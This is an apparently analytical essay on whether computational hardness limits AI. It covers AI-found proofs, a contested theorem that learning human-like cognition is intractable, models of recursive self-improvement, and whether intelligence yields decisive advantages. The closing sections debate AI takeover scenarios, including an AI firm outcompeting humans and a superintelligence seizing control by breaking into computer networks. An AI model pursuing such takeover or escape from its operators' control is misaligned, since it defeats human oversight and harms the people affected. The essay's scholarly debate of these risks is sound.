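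The full Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody had a readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

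### How the theorems and the results can both stand

None of these proofs contradicts Fischer and Rabin or the NP-completeness of Gödel's problem. The October release includes a new theorem about what algorithms can't do, which also applies to the model that proved it. It shows that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether the equation has a solution in fractions.

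The hardness theorems and the results in theorem proving concern different statements. Fischer and Rabin's hard sentences encode extremely long computations, and nobody had conjectured any of them. Mathematicians choose questions that connect with theories they already have, so some of the lemmas a proof needs may already have been proved. A question can stay open because it is unusually hard, or because the few people who know the right techniques haven't tried them on it or have tried them in the wrong combination.

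Some famous questions have short answers. Paul Erdős's unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's conjecture about it in 18 pages, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, although the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the difference came from one deep result that the paper could cite but that Lean's library didn't yet contain. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions in an earlier batch, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public rates.

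The Riemann hypothesis has no known proof. A proof that people could read might be long by human standards, but it would be tiny compared with what a worst-case bound allows. If proofs could be as long as 2^n steps for a statement of n symbols, a statement of 300 symbols might need about 10^90 steps.

Length is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to find. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, with ten options at each, so that an exhaustive search would have to cover 10^100 sequences. If one can guess 19 intermediate results that divide the proof into 20 stretches of five steps, there are only 10^5 sequences to try for each stretch, or two million in all. Guessing the right intermediate results is a large part of mathematical skill. If P ≠ NP, no efficient agent can do it for every theorem that has a reasonably short proof, but one agent could still do it much more often than another.

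Dean and Naibo are right that deciding arbitrary statements is intractable, but their premise that this measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians actually ask now looks wrong. Their claim that such questions are hard for computers and people for the same reason also looks doubtful. If a model can settle a question with a few hours of computing after specialists have failed for decades, computational complexity is probably not why the specialists failed.

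### The problems that AI did not solve

More than 90% of the problems in the October release stayed unsolved, and about 6% were fully solved. Published successes are also selected, so a list of problems fixed in advance is a useful check. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

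The fact that a problem is still unsolved is weak evidence that complexity puts it out of reach. Someone who accepts the argument from hardness might explain all the unsolved problems this way, and may be right about some of them. A few may have no proof from the usual axioms, or only proofs of hopeless length. But at the beginning of September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, and then moved them to Navier–Stokes because it looked more promising. Anyone who had taken the failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of intractability would have been wrong within three months, though P versus NP is still open.

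The successes don't justify a general conclusion either. The 4,000 problems weren't a random sample of all mathematical statements, and it isn't clear what a fair sample would be. A system could prove every conjecture mathematicians have published and still run out of time on the sentences Fischer and Rabin constructed.

In 2022 Fortnow argued that computing was heading towards what he called Optiland, where people would get the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. He saw mathematics as one of the remaining obstacles, and thought AI was a long way from being able to take one of his research papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them. In November 2026 he wrote on Computational Complexity that he had failed to imagine that in less than five years models would find the proofs themselves. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, but he still believes that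 P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

Optiland requires only that most of the problems people want to solve, other than breaking codes, are not among the hard NP problems. It doesn't require P = NP, or even that NP problems be easy on average, since cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical inputs. Fortnow thinks counterexamples are running out, and he asks what else P = NP would let anyone do that they can't already do by other means.

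Gödel's letter describes a machine whose failure to find a proof of length n would show that no such proof exists, so mathematicians could stop looking. OpenAI's model failed on more than 3,600 problems, but those failures did not show whether the problems had short proofs.

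## The claimed proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have formally proved, using NP-hardness, that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. They conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it such as language or perception. They call such systems decoys.

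Their paper replies to AI companies that describe human-level AI as inevitable, and to psychologists who treat AI systems as models of the mind. It is more precise than Walsh's or Myhrvold's version of the argument from hardness because it states a formal problem and proves a theorem about it. Readers can therefore find the exact step where the argument fails.

### The learning problem

In the paper, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants a program that behaves like a person. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random looks human in s with probability |B_s|/|B|.

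Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

when s comes from the same distribution as her examples. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose there are only two possible behaviours and people always choose the same one in a given situation. Guessing is then right half the time, and with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, Ingenia's program has to be right 51% of the time. Her search may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than 1/n^d either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

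These terms answer the objection that an agent rarely needs the exact optimum, because Ingenia only has to beat chance by a little, some of the time. Her data contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and she knows that a good enough program of the permitted length exists. Real engineers work with text scraped from the internet and have no such assurance. Every candidate program also runs in polynomial time, so the claimed difficulty lies in finding the program, not in running it. The paper argues that if the problem is intractable even for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for everybody else.

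### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k. One of two things is true of these pairs, and the task is to determine which:

- some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time;
- no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

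With n = 100 and c = 1/2, the task is to distinguish a program that is always right from programs that are right at most 50.1% of the time. Surprisingly, Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard, using randomized reductions that can occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. Treat x as the situation and y as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k. Run M on samples, stopping it if it exceeds its time limit, and test any program it returns on fresh samples. Because M may succeed only occasionally, repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists; otherwise, answer that none does.

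If a perfect program exists, repeated runs of M will eventually return a program that is right at least 51% of the time. Even if M succeeds in only 1% of its runs, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 4 in 100,000. If no program beats 50.1%, M cannot return one that does, and a million fresh samples are more than enough to distinguish 50.1% from 51%. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so M would give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

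The usual assumption that rules this out is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of decision problems that randomised polynomial-time programs can solve with a small chance of error. This assumption implies P ≠ NP and is also unproven. If it is true, no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning for every distribution that a fast program can sample.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity would necessarily take astronomical amounts of time and data. NP-hardness doesn't imply exponential time, and the theorem gives no bound for any particular n, so it can't establish that situations of the size people deal with would take an astronomical amount of time. The claim about data has even less support. In Hirahara's problem, a number of samples proportional to the length of the program is enough to reduce the question to one about a finite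 list of examples. The search for a short program that fits those examples may still take too long.

### Where the hard cases come from

In Hirahara's construction, whenever a perfect program exists, it computes a very simple rule. The rule picks out certain positions in the string and gives the answer 1 if an odd number of them contain a 1. For instance, if the positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is 1, because those positions contain three 1s, an odd number.

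As Hirahara points out, finding a rule of this kind that fits the examples is easy. Each example gives an equation about which positions count, and the equations can be solved by the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. The NP-hard problem is deciding whether some rule that fits can be described much more briefly than by listing its positions, for example as "every prime-numbered position".

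For strings of 1,000 bits, a list of positions takes 1,000 bits, plus a short program to apply it. If K is larger than that, Ingenia can finish by solving the equations and writing down the list. The cases behind the AI-by-Learning theorem are therefore hard only when K, the limit on the length of her program, is roughly less than the length of the description of a single situation.

Actual machine learning is nowhere near that limit. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2012 image classifier with 60 million adjustable weights, which take about 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each. Its input, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, takes about 1.2 million bits. They do say that an engineer can raise K by buying more memory, but raising K past n removes the particular hard cases on which their proof depends.

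Other hard cases don't depend on a tight limit. If secure ciphers exist, then someone with the key can compute y from x quickly, but nobody without it can predict y noticeably better than chance, however long a program they write. Leslie Valiant observed in 1984, in the paper that founded the mathematical theory of learning, that cryptography makes some functions unlearnable in this way. The theorem could therefore drop the restrictive K, but its proof would have to assume more than that NP is hard in the worst case.

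Proving the claim would probably require settling an open question in complexity theory. Hirahara recounts a 2021 result, obtained with Mikito Nanashima, that if NP problems are easy on average, then learning is feasible for every distribution that a small circuit can sample. A proof that unrestricted learning over such distributions is NP-hard would thus rule out Heuristica, the open possibility that P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average.

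### Guerzhoy's objection

The more serious problem would remain even if the theorem were stronger. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the argument uses D in two different ways. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in the proof D is any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample.

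The reduction needs the second meaning because it runs M on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people, and relies on M to learn from them. A method that worked only on human behaviour might return rubbish on those samples, so its existence would imply nothing about the NP-hard problem. If M has to work on every samplable distribution, the proof succeeds, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which theorists have known since Valiant.

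Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with what they show. The proof uses no property of D except that a fast program can sample it, so the same reasoning would "prove" that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet the 2012 classifier included the right label among its five best guesses for more than 80% of the test photographs, whereas five random guesses from the thousand labels would include it 0.5% of the time. Guerzhoy also gives an obviously easy example, deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

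(People checked the ImageNet labels, so a photograph with its label is itself a situation paired with a human behaviour. The authors can reply that naming objects from a fixed list is a narrow task, unlike perception in general. That is a fair distinction, but their proof doesn't draw it.)

The theorem is about the worst case over distributions, much as the NP-completeness of SAT is about the worst case over formulas. Guerzhoy compares the paper's conclusion to calling one particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when that formula might be an instance of 2-SAT, which is in P. For each learning method, the theorem says there is a distribution that defeats it, but a different method might learn that distribution easily.

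Any single formula can be decided by either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no". Likewise, suppose that human behaviour is one fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that some algorithm generates it. A "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that algorithm would solve Ingenia's problem immediately. Nobody knows how to write this method down, so it is no help to an engineer, but its existence would contradict van Rooij and colleagues' claim that no tractable method can exist. The claim therefore only makes sense for an infinite family of distributions, and to support their conclusion, that family would have to contain recognisably human behaviour and still include the hard cases.

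Guerzhoy's point also defeats the argument from ideal conditions. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's because she has clean data and a low pass mark, but harder because she must handle every samplable distribution. Nobody has shown how these differences balance, so the difficulty of her problem is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

### Could human behaviour contain the hard cases?

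A defender might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include something like Hirahara's rules or a cipher. People can follow almost any procedure with a pen and enough paper. When someone encrypts messages by hand, each message is a situation and the encrypted result is the behaviour.

Guerzhoy doubts that this will work. People have small working memories and usually write down their intermediate steps, and if those steps are in the data, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out both the steps and a secret key, prediction may well be impossible, but it is impossible for other people too, so failing at it doesn't make a program less human. People were taught most of the complicated procedures they carry out, so descriptions or code that a learner could study probably exist.

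Human behaviour may still have parts that are hard to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to identify a part that no fast method can learn and explain why failing to learn it matters.

A proof that no method can learn human behaviour would also have to rule out every inductive bias that might suit human behaviour. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions about likely patterns that a learning method brings to its data. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but methods differ enormously on particular problems. The 2012 classifier, for example, was a convolutional network, which suits photographs because it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a good bias for human behaviour, but their failure would not prove mathematically that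 none exists.

### Brains and the tractable cognition thesis

Any theory on which human minds are intractable to produce has to account for the fact that they exist. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises this problem for people who think that minds are physical. If physical processes can't tractably produce beings with human language, and P ≠ NP, then the appearance of such beings on Earth was exponentially unlikely. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept that conclusion.

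Evolution didn't face the problem in the theorem, so that choice doesn't seem forced. Ingenia has to match a distribution that somebody fixed in advance. Evolution had no target, and whatever its products did became human behaviour by definition. It could have produced many other capable minds instead. It is also possible that producing a mind was never one of the hard cases, which is a less drastic conclusion than P = NP.

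Children are a better example because they do have a target. Within a few years they learn to speak and act like the people around them, largely by watching and listening. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with a human brain, which evolution has already shaped for the purpose. But their theorem is supposed to cover every possible learning method. If cognition is computation, as they grant, then a simulated newborn brain is one such method, and whatever it has inherited is its inductive bias. Engineers may be unable to build one, but that would be because they don't know what is in the newborn brain or lack the computing power to simulate it, and neither obstacle appears in the proof.

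Van Rooij's earlier work strengthens this point. In 2008 she defended the tractable cognition thesis, that minds compute only functions that can be computed efficiently. Under this thesis, a psychological theory is flawed if it implies that people solve an intractable problem whenever they recognise a face or revise a belief.

*Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, 2026) explains a looser standard of efficiency than polynomial time, called fixed-parameter tractability. An algorithm meets it if its running time is at most f(k) × n^a, where n is the size of the input, a is a constant, and k is some feature of the input that stays small. The function f may grow exponentially, but it depends only on k. For example, the Vertex Cover problem asks whether k points can touch every link in a network. An algorithm can solve it by repeatedly taking a link not yet touched and trying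 each of its two ends in turn. The search stops after k choices, so there are at most 2^k branches, each needing one pass through the network. With k = 10 and a million links, that is about a billion steps, although the problem is NP-hard when k can be large.

Psychologists who find that their theory is intractable often say that the mind uses a heuristic. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject this explanation. If a theory says that people compute one function, a heuristic that computes a different one doesn't explain how they compute the first. They recommend changing the theory so that it describes a function people could realistically compute.

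The same advice applies to AI-by-Learning. The 2024 paper lists learning among the human capacities that cognitive science should explain, and people evidently learn to behave like other people. The tractable cognition thesis implies that this learning is tractable, so it can't be AI-by-Learning in its general form. Human behaviour presumably has some structure that the general problem leaves out. The theorem can't settle whether a machine could use that structure, because it applies only to the general problem.

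### The replies, and who has to prove what

Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* reports on a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in which van Rooij and Guest warn researchers against using AI systems as substitutes for human thinking. In the article, they still treat the intractability of approximating human cognition as established. Guerzhoy's objection appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, and the theorem's authors do not seem to have answered it in a journal since.

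Before that, the proof could already be defended on the grounds that it covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a social media post by van Rooij both present this restriction as significant. It excludes some absurd cases, such as distributions that would take longer than the age of the universe to produce one example, but it doesn't exclude ciphers or strings of nonsense that no person would ever write. Van Rooij's post of September 2026 places cognitive functions among the tractable ones, but that doesn't rule these out either. A function can be easy to compute and still be hopeless to learn, as with a cipher that anyone with the key can run quickly.

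The stronger reply in the 2024 paper is about the burden of proof. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable is claiming that a search will succeed, and must prove both that a tractable procedure for the search can exist and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. He has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and doesn't claim to have done so.

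Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning is intractable in general, so the optimists must show that human behaviour is a special case. Guerzhoy thinks a proof about human behaviour needs a premise about human behaviour, and he seems clearly right about the proof. Because the optimists have no proof, "inevitable" is an overstatement, but van Rooij and colleagues call the claim false, which requires the missing premise. Engineers also rarely meet the standard that van Rooij and colleagues set for the optimists. Nobody has proved that SAT solvers will be fast on next year's industrial formulas, but people have good grounds for expecting them to solve many of them.

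### What present models can and can't settle

Language models are evidence that human writing has learnable structure. Engineers first train them to predict the next word of text that people wrote. If each next word depended on the preceding text the way a cipher's output depends on its input, a trained model would predict no better than chance. Models do far better than chance, and larger ones trained on more text have generally done better still, so at least a good deal of human writing is not like the hard cases.

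That evidence can't refute the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows without limit and so is compatible with any score on a finite test. But the evidence counts heavily against the further claim that present systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard and don't approximate human behaviour at all. At the lengths of text that people read and write, predicting the next word is a task of the required form, and models beat chance by a wide margin.

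Van Rooij and colleagues expect the resemblance to disappear under stricter tests, and they cite studies in which it did, including one on how models handle less common features of language. Such failures are evidence that particular systems differ from people, but they are little evidence of intractability, because an imperfect copy of a learnable behaviour would also fail strict tests. Van Rooij and colleagues also write that if a system seems very human-like, the tester has not been critical enough, which makes it hard to say what result would count against their claim.

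The paper's claim that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations does not imply that they will be wrong in a large share of situations. About 10^30 different situations can be described with 100 bits. A program that behaved like a person in 99.9% of them would still be wrong in about 10^27.

What counts as human-like is still undecided. The formal problem takes the set B_s of human behaviours as given, but nobody has a mathematical definition of it for a conversation or a scientific problem. Guerzhoy mentions one candidate, an extended Turing test in which even experts can't distinguish a system's language from a person's in any context. He notes that not all sceptics would accept it. A cognitive scientist who wants to know how people think has reason to reject it, since a program could give the same answers as a person through an entirely different process.

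The paper uses "human-like" and "human-level" as if one theorem covered both, but a program that is better than people at a task does not behave like them. A model that proves a conjecture specialists had failed to prove for decades does what almost no person would have done, and Ingenia's scoring rule would count this as a failure. A chess program that always finds stronger moves than a grandmaster would also score badly. Even an intractability proof that covered the real distribution of human behaviour would therefore limit only how well a machine can learn to imitate people from examples. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, became stronger than any human Go player without studying human games.

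## Whether hardness narrows the gap between stronger and weaker agents

AlphaGo Zero didn't have to imitate anyone, but it played the same intractable game as its human rivals and became much better at it. The argument from hardness allows for this. Its last two premises are that solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards (premise 4) and that such rewards don't accumulate into a large advantage (premise 5). No theorem about NP-hardness or PSPACE-hardness concerns rewards, so both premises need other support.

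### A limit on both sides

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a passage in which Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP matters a great deal for AI but implies nothing about differences between people and machines. His reason is that it would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well. He says in the same passage that robots could defeat humanity with nothing more than better heuristics, and that a proof that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

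Hardness limits every agent, but it can widen the gap between stronger and weaker ones as well as narrow it. Because noughts and crosses is easy, a careful child can always force a draw, and a supercomputer can do no better. Chess is hard enough that even world champions make mistakes, and programs beat them by making fewer. If people could play chess perfectly, no program could win a match against them. In roulette, no amount of thought improves the odds on a fair wheel, so a stronger agent has no advantage.

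### Naam's model of self-improvement

In 2014, Ramez Naam wrote two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog disputing the idea that each machine will design a smarter one in less time than the last took. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, he argues that gains are likely to be small because interesting problems get harder faster than their size grows. For example, the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry take about N² steps for a problem of size N. If designing intelligence is similar, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only 19%, and the process would top out at twice the first AI's intelligence.

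A simple rule reproduces these figures. Suppose a designer of intelligence I does work proportional to I in a fixed period, and designing a mind of intelligence J takes work proportional to J². The human team has I = 1 and designs a mind with J = 2, so J² = 4I, or J = 2√I.

| Designer's intelligence | Successor's intelligence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 2.83 | 3.36 | 19% |
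| 3.36 | 3.67 | 9% |
| 3.67 | 3.83 | 4% |

A designer with I = 4 can only produce another mind with J = 4, so improvement stops there.

The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. If the work is proportional to J^k, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)), which is about 2.8 when k is 3, 4 when k is 2, and 2,048 when k is 1.1. When k is 1, intelligence doubles every time and there is no ceiling. If the work is proportional to e^J, the ceiling is about 3.1.

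Nobody has measured k, and complexity theory doesn't give its value. The N² in chemistry describes how the computation needed to simulate a molecule grows with the molecule's size, and Naam uses it only as an analogy. "Design a mind twice as intelligent" isn't a formal problem with a known complexity class, and proving some version of it NP-hard wouldn't determine k either. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose answer depends on several probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough.

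### More computing, more copies and a high ceiling

*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam holds computing fixed, although a capable agent could get more. Under the simple rule, R times as much computing gives J² = 4RI and raises the ceiling from 4 to 4R, so a hundredfold increase raises it to 400. If difficulty grows exponentially, the same hundredfold increase raises the ceiling only from 3.1 to 8.8, and a millionfold increase raises it to about 19. The objection is therefore strong if difficulty grows as a modest power of intelligence, but much weaker if it grows exponentially. Naam did say that the graphs in his second post left out hardware that would have arrived anyway.

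Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet has never set off runaway improvement. He is right, but processors didn't converge on a ceiling of four either. By his own account, the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Growing inputs explain much of this. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An industry with steeply diminishing returns can still grow exponentially for decades if it keeps adding people and money.

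Copying is another way to add inputs. Naam originally wrote in his first post that the AI's successor would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI. Branwen replied that this made no sense, because the AI could easily copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam's updated figures avoid this problem, but they still leave out what many copies could do together. Branwen imagines people scanning human brains and running them as software. These minds would be no better than anyone else at NP-hard problems, but they could outnumber biological people and transform the economy.

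A thousand copies rarely get a thousand times as much done, though. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if a tenth of a job can't be divided or sped up, no number of workers can finish the job more than ten times as fast. Mukunda reports that researchers at Anthropic expect such bottlenecks even with self-improving AI.

Even where improvement converges, the ceiling may be far above human level. In Naam's example, it is four times the intelligence of the entire team that built the first AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a singularity, never claimed that growth had to continue forever. Growth that eventually stops could still put an AI beyond its operators' control.

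Branwen also compares animals by neuron count. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so each extra neuron apparently contributes less than the one before. Yet people, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet. The comparison is rough, since elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but it shows that diminishing returns to a resource are compatible with enormous differences in power between those with more of it and those with less.

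### How small edges add up

Branwen's example of a chess match between Komodo and Magnus Carlsen shows how an advantage in single games becomes an advantage in a match. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For the 476 points between the 2016 version of Komodo and Carlsen at his peak, this gives about 0.94. Suppose that is Komodo's chance of winning each game, that there are no draws, and that the games are independent. Komodo loses a five-game match only if it loses at least three games, and the probability of that is

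10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002.

That is one match in 500, which gives Branwen's figure of a 99.8% chance of winning. Draws would make an upset even less likely. For example, a program that won 88% of its games and drew the rest would also score 0.94, but it would never lose a match.

The gap has grown since 2016. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best programs above 3600, which implies an expected score of at least 0.98 against Carlsen at his peak. (Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so comparisons with human ratings are approximate.)

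Repetition matters more when the edge is small. The table gives the chance that the stronger player wins most of the games in a match, again assuming no draws.

| Chance of winning one game | 5 games | 101 games | 1,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Small advantages can also compound. An investor who earns 7% a year instead of 6% and reinvests it all has 60% more money after fifty years. Something similar happens when a project needs a long series of steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time is almost as good at a single step as one that gets it right 99.9% of the time. But over a hundred steps, the first agent finishes without error 37% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

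A single small advantage may be enough to win a contest. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief break in the stormy weather over the English Channel, and the Allies landed in Normandy on the 6th. German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue, and several German commanders were away from their posts. The Allies needed a better forecast than the Germans had for only a day or two, not for the whole summer.

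### Luck, delay and missing data

Small edges matter much less when there are few chances to use them. A player with a 51% chance of winning each game wins only 52% of five-game matches, so the result is almost entirely luck. A government that faces a decision about going to war only a few times a century is in a similar position.

The errors must also be largely independent. If all of a company's plans rest on the same wrong forecast of demand, making more plans won't average out the mistake. Copies of a program also share its weaknesses. Anyone who learns the trap that defeats KataGo, the superhuman Go program, can use it against every copy of that version.

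Delay limits even an agent with excellent judgement. Mukunda argues that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting have plenty of data, fast feedback and clear right answers, whereas cancer research requires years-long experiments on living things. Suppose that developing a drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of trials. An agent that did all the thinking in a second would save only one of those ten years. Mukunda grants that greater intelligence might also raise the share of candidate drugs that work, which could matter more than the year saved. If one candidate in five works instead of one in ten, researchers need to test half as many on average to find one that works.

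Sometimes progress is limited by physical resources. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which employed many of the world's best physicists to design the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, according to a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Mukunda cites. About 80% went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. In other cases progress is limited by data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator results needed to choose between them, which a cleverer physicist would lack too.

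Mukunda concludes that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep climbing, because people use it first where feedback is best, and it helps less with the problems that remain. This is a good reason to expect uneven gains but a weaker reason to expect small ones, since a few fast-moving fields could matter a great deal. AI research may be one of them. Mukunda cites a model from the research group Forethought in which fully automated AI research has a roughly 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one, even with returns that fall as software approaches its limits.

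None of these obstacles comes from computational hardness. An agent that could solve every NP-complete problem instantly would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

### Barak and Edelman on long-range plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence would bring only small gains in long-range strategy, such as running a company for a decade or seizing control from humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields.

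They call producing a bridge design, a program or a scientific paper a short-term goal, because people can judge the result on its own merits as soon as it is finished. But nobody can assess a ten-year business strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. The relevant contest, in their view, is between an AI that pursues long-term goals and people who have short-term AI systems to help them. They imagine two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The all-AI firm wins easily only if AI is much better than a person at the chief executive's job.

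Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow until they swamp a forecast. A sophisticated weather model is far better than a simple one for the next few days, but over longer periods its advantage shrinks, until both do about as well as a guess based on the season. They expect the same for companies and countries. Simple rules can answer some questions, such as how to play noughts and crosses, and nobody can answer others, such as where a roulette ball will land. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip both kinds and work on the questions in between, where effort pays off.

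According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely therefore lets a player predict only about four more collisions, since 5⁴ is 625. Exhaustive search scales in a similar way, with a million times more computing adding only about 20 variables. But the limit in pinball comes from imprecise measurement, so even a computer of unlimited speed would face it.

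Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence that quick processing of information is not the key to leadership. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. If quick processing were the key, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average.

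They also expect long-range planning to be hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a series of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do, so the system has few successes to learn from on the longer task. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do.

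### Replies to the essay

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter restated its claim as the view that people are already nearly as good at long-term strategy as possible, so even a computer the size of Jupiter couldn't do much better. Put that way, the claim needs much more evidence. Chaos puts some limit on prediction, but that doesn't imply that human executives have reached it.

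Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected to the use of chaos theory. She argued that measurement errors wipe out all information about the starting point only in systems that stay within bounds, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a very long time. The reply was that long-run growth is predictable, but a fairly simple rule predicts it about as well as anything can, and the rest is noise. This is plausible for a country's total output, but less convincing for a company deciding which technology to develop, because the company's choice affects what happens.

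A player can also choose how much chaos to face. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that a pinball player can do better than others by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Similarly, an agent can pursue a long-term goal through a series of short plans that it revises as events unfold. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a superintelligence with no advantage in elaborate long-term schemes would instead use simple plans that exploit its strengths, such as breaking into computer networks.

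Barak and Edelman expect people to defend those networks with their own AI systems, so the outcome depends largely on whether the defenders' tools are as good and as reliable as the attacker's. One commenter doubted they would be, since people often struggle to get chatbots to do what they want.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence about machines, because companies select their leaders for many traits at once. Suppose the ability to lead depends equally on twelve independent traits, one of which is intelligence. People three standard deviations above average in overall ability will then be, on average, only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is close to the figure for the executives, even though, by assumption, more intelligence makes anyone a better leader. The calculation does support Barak and Edelman on one point, since intelligence explains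 only a twelfth of the variation in leadership among people in this example. But it provides no evidence that the benefit stops at the top of the human range, and a machine could be far above that range.

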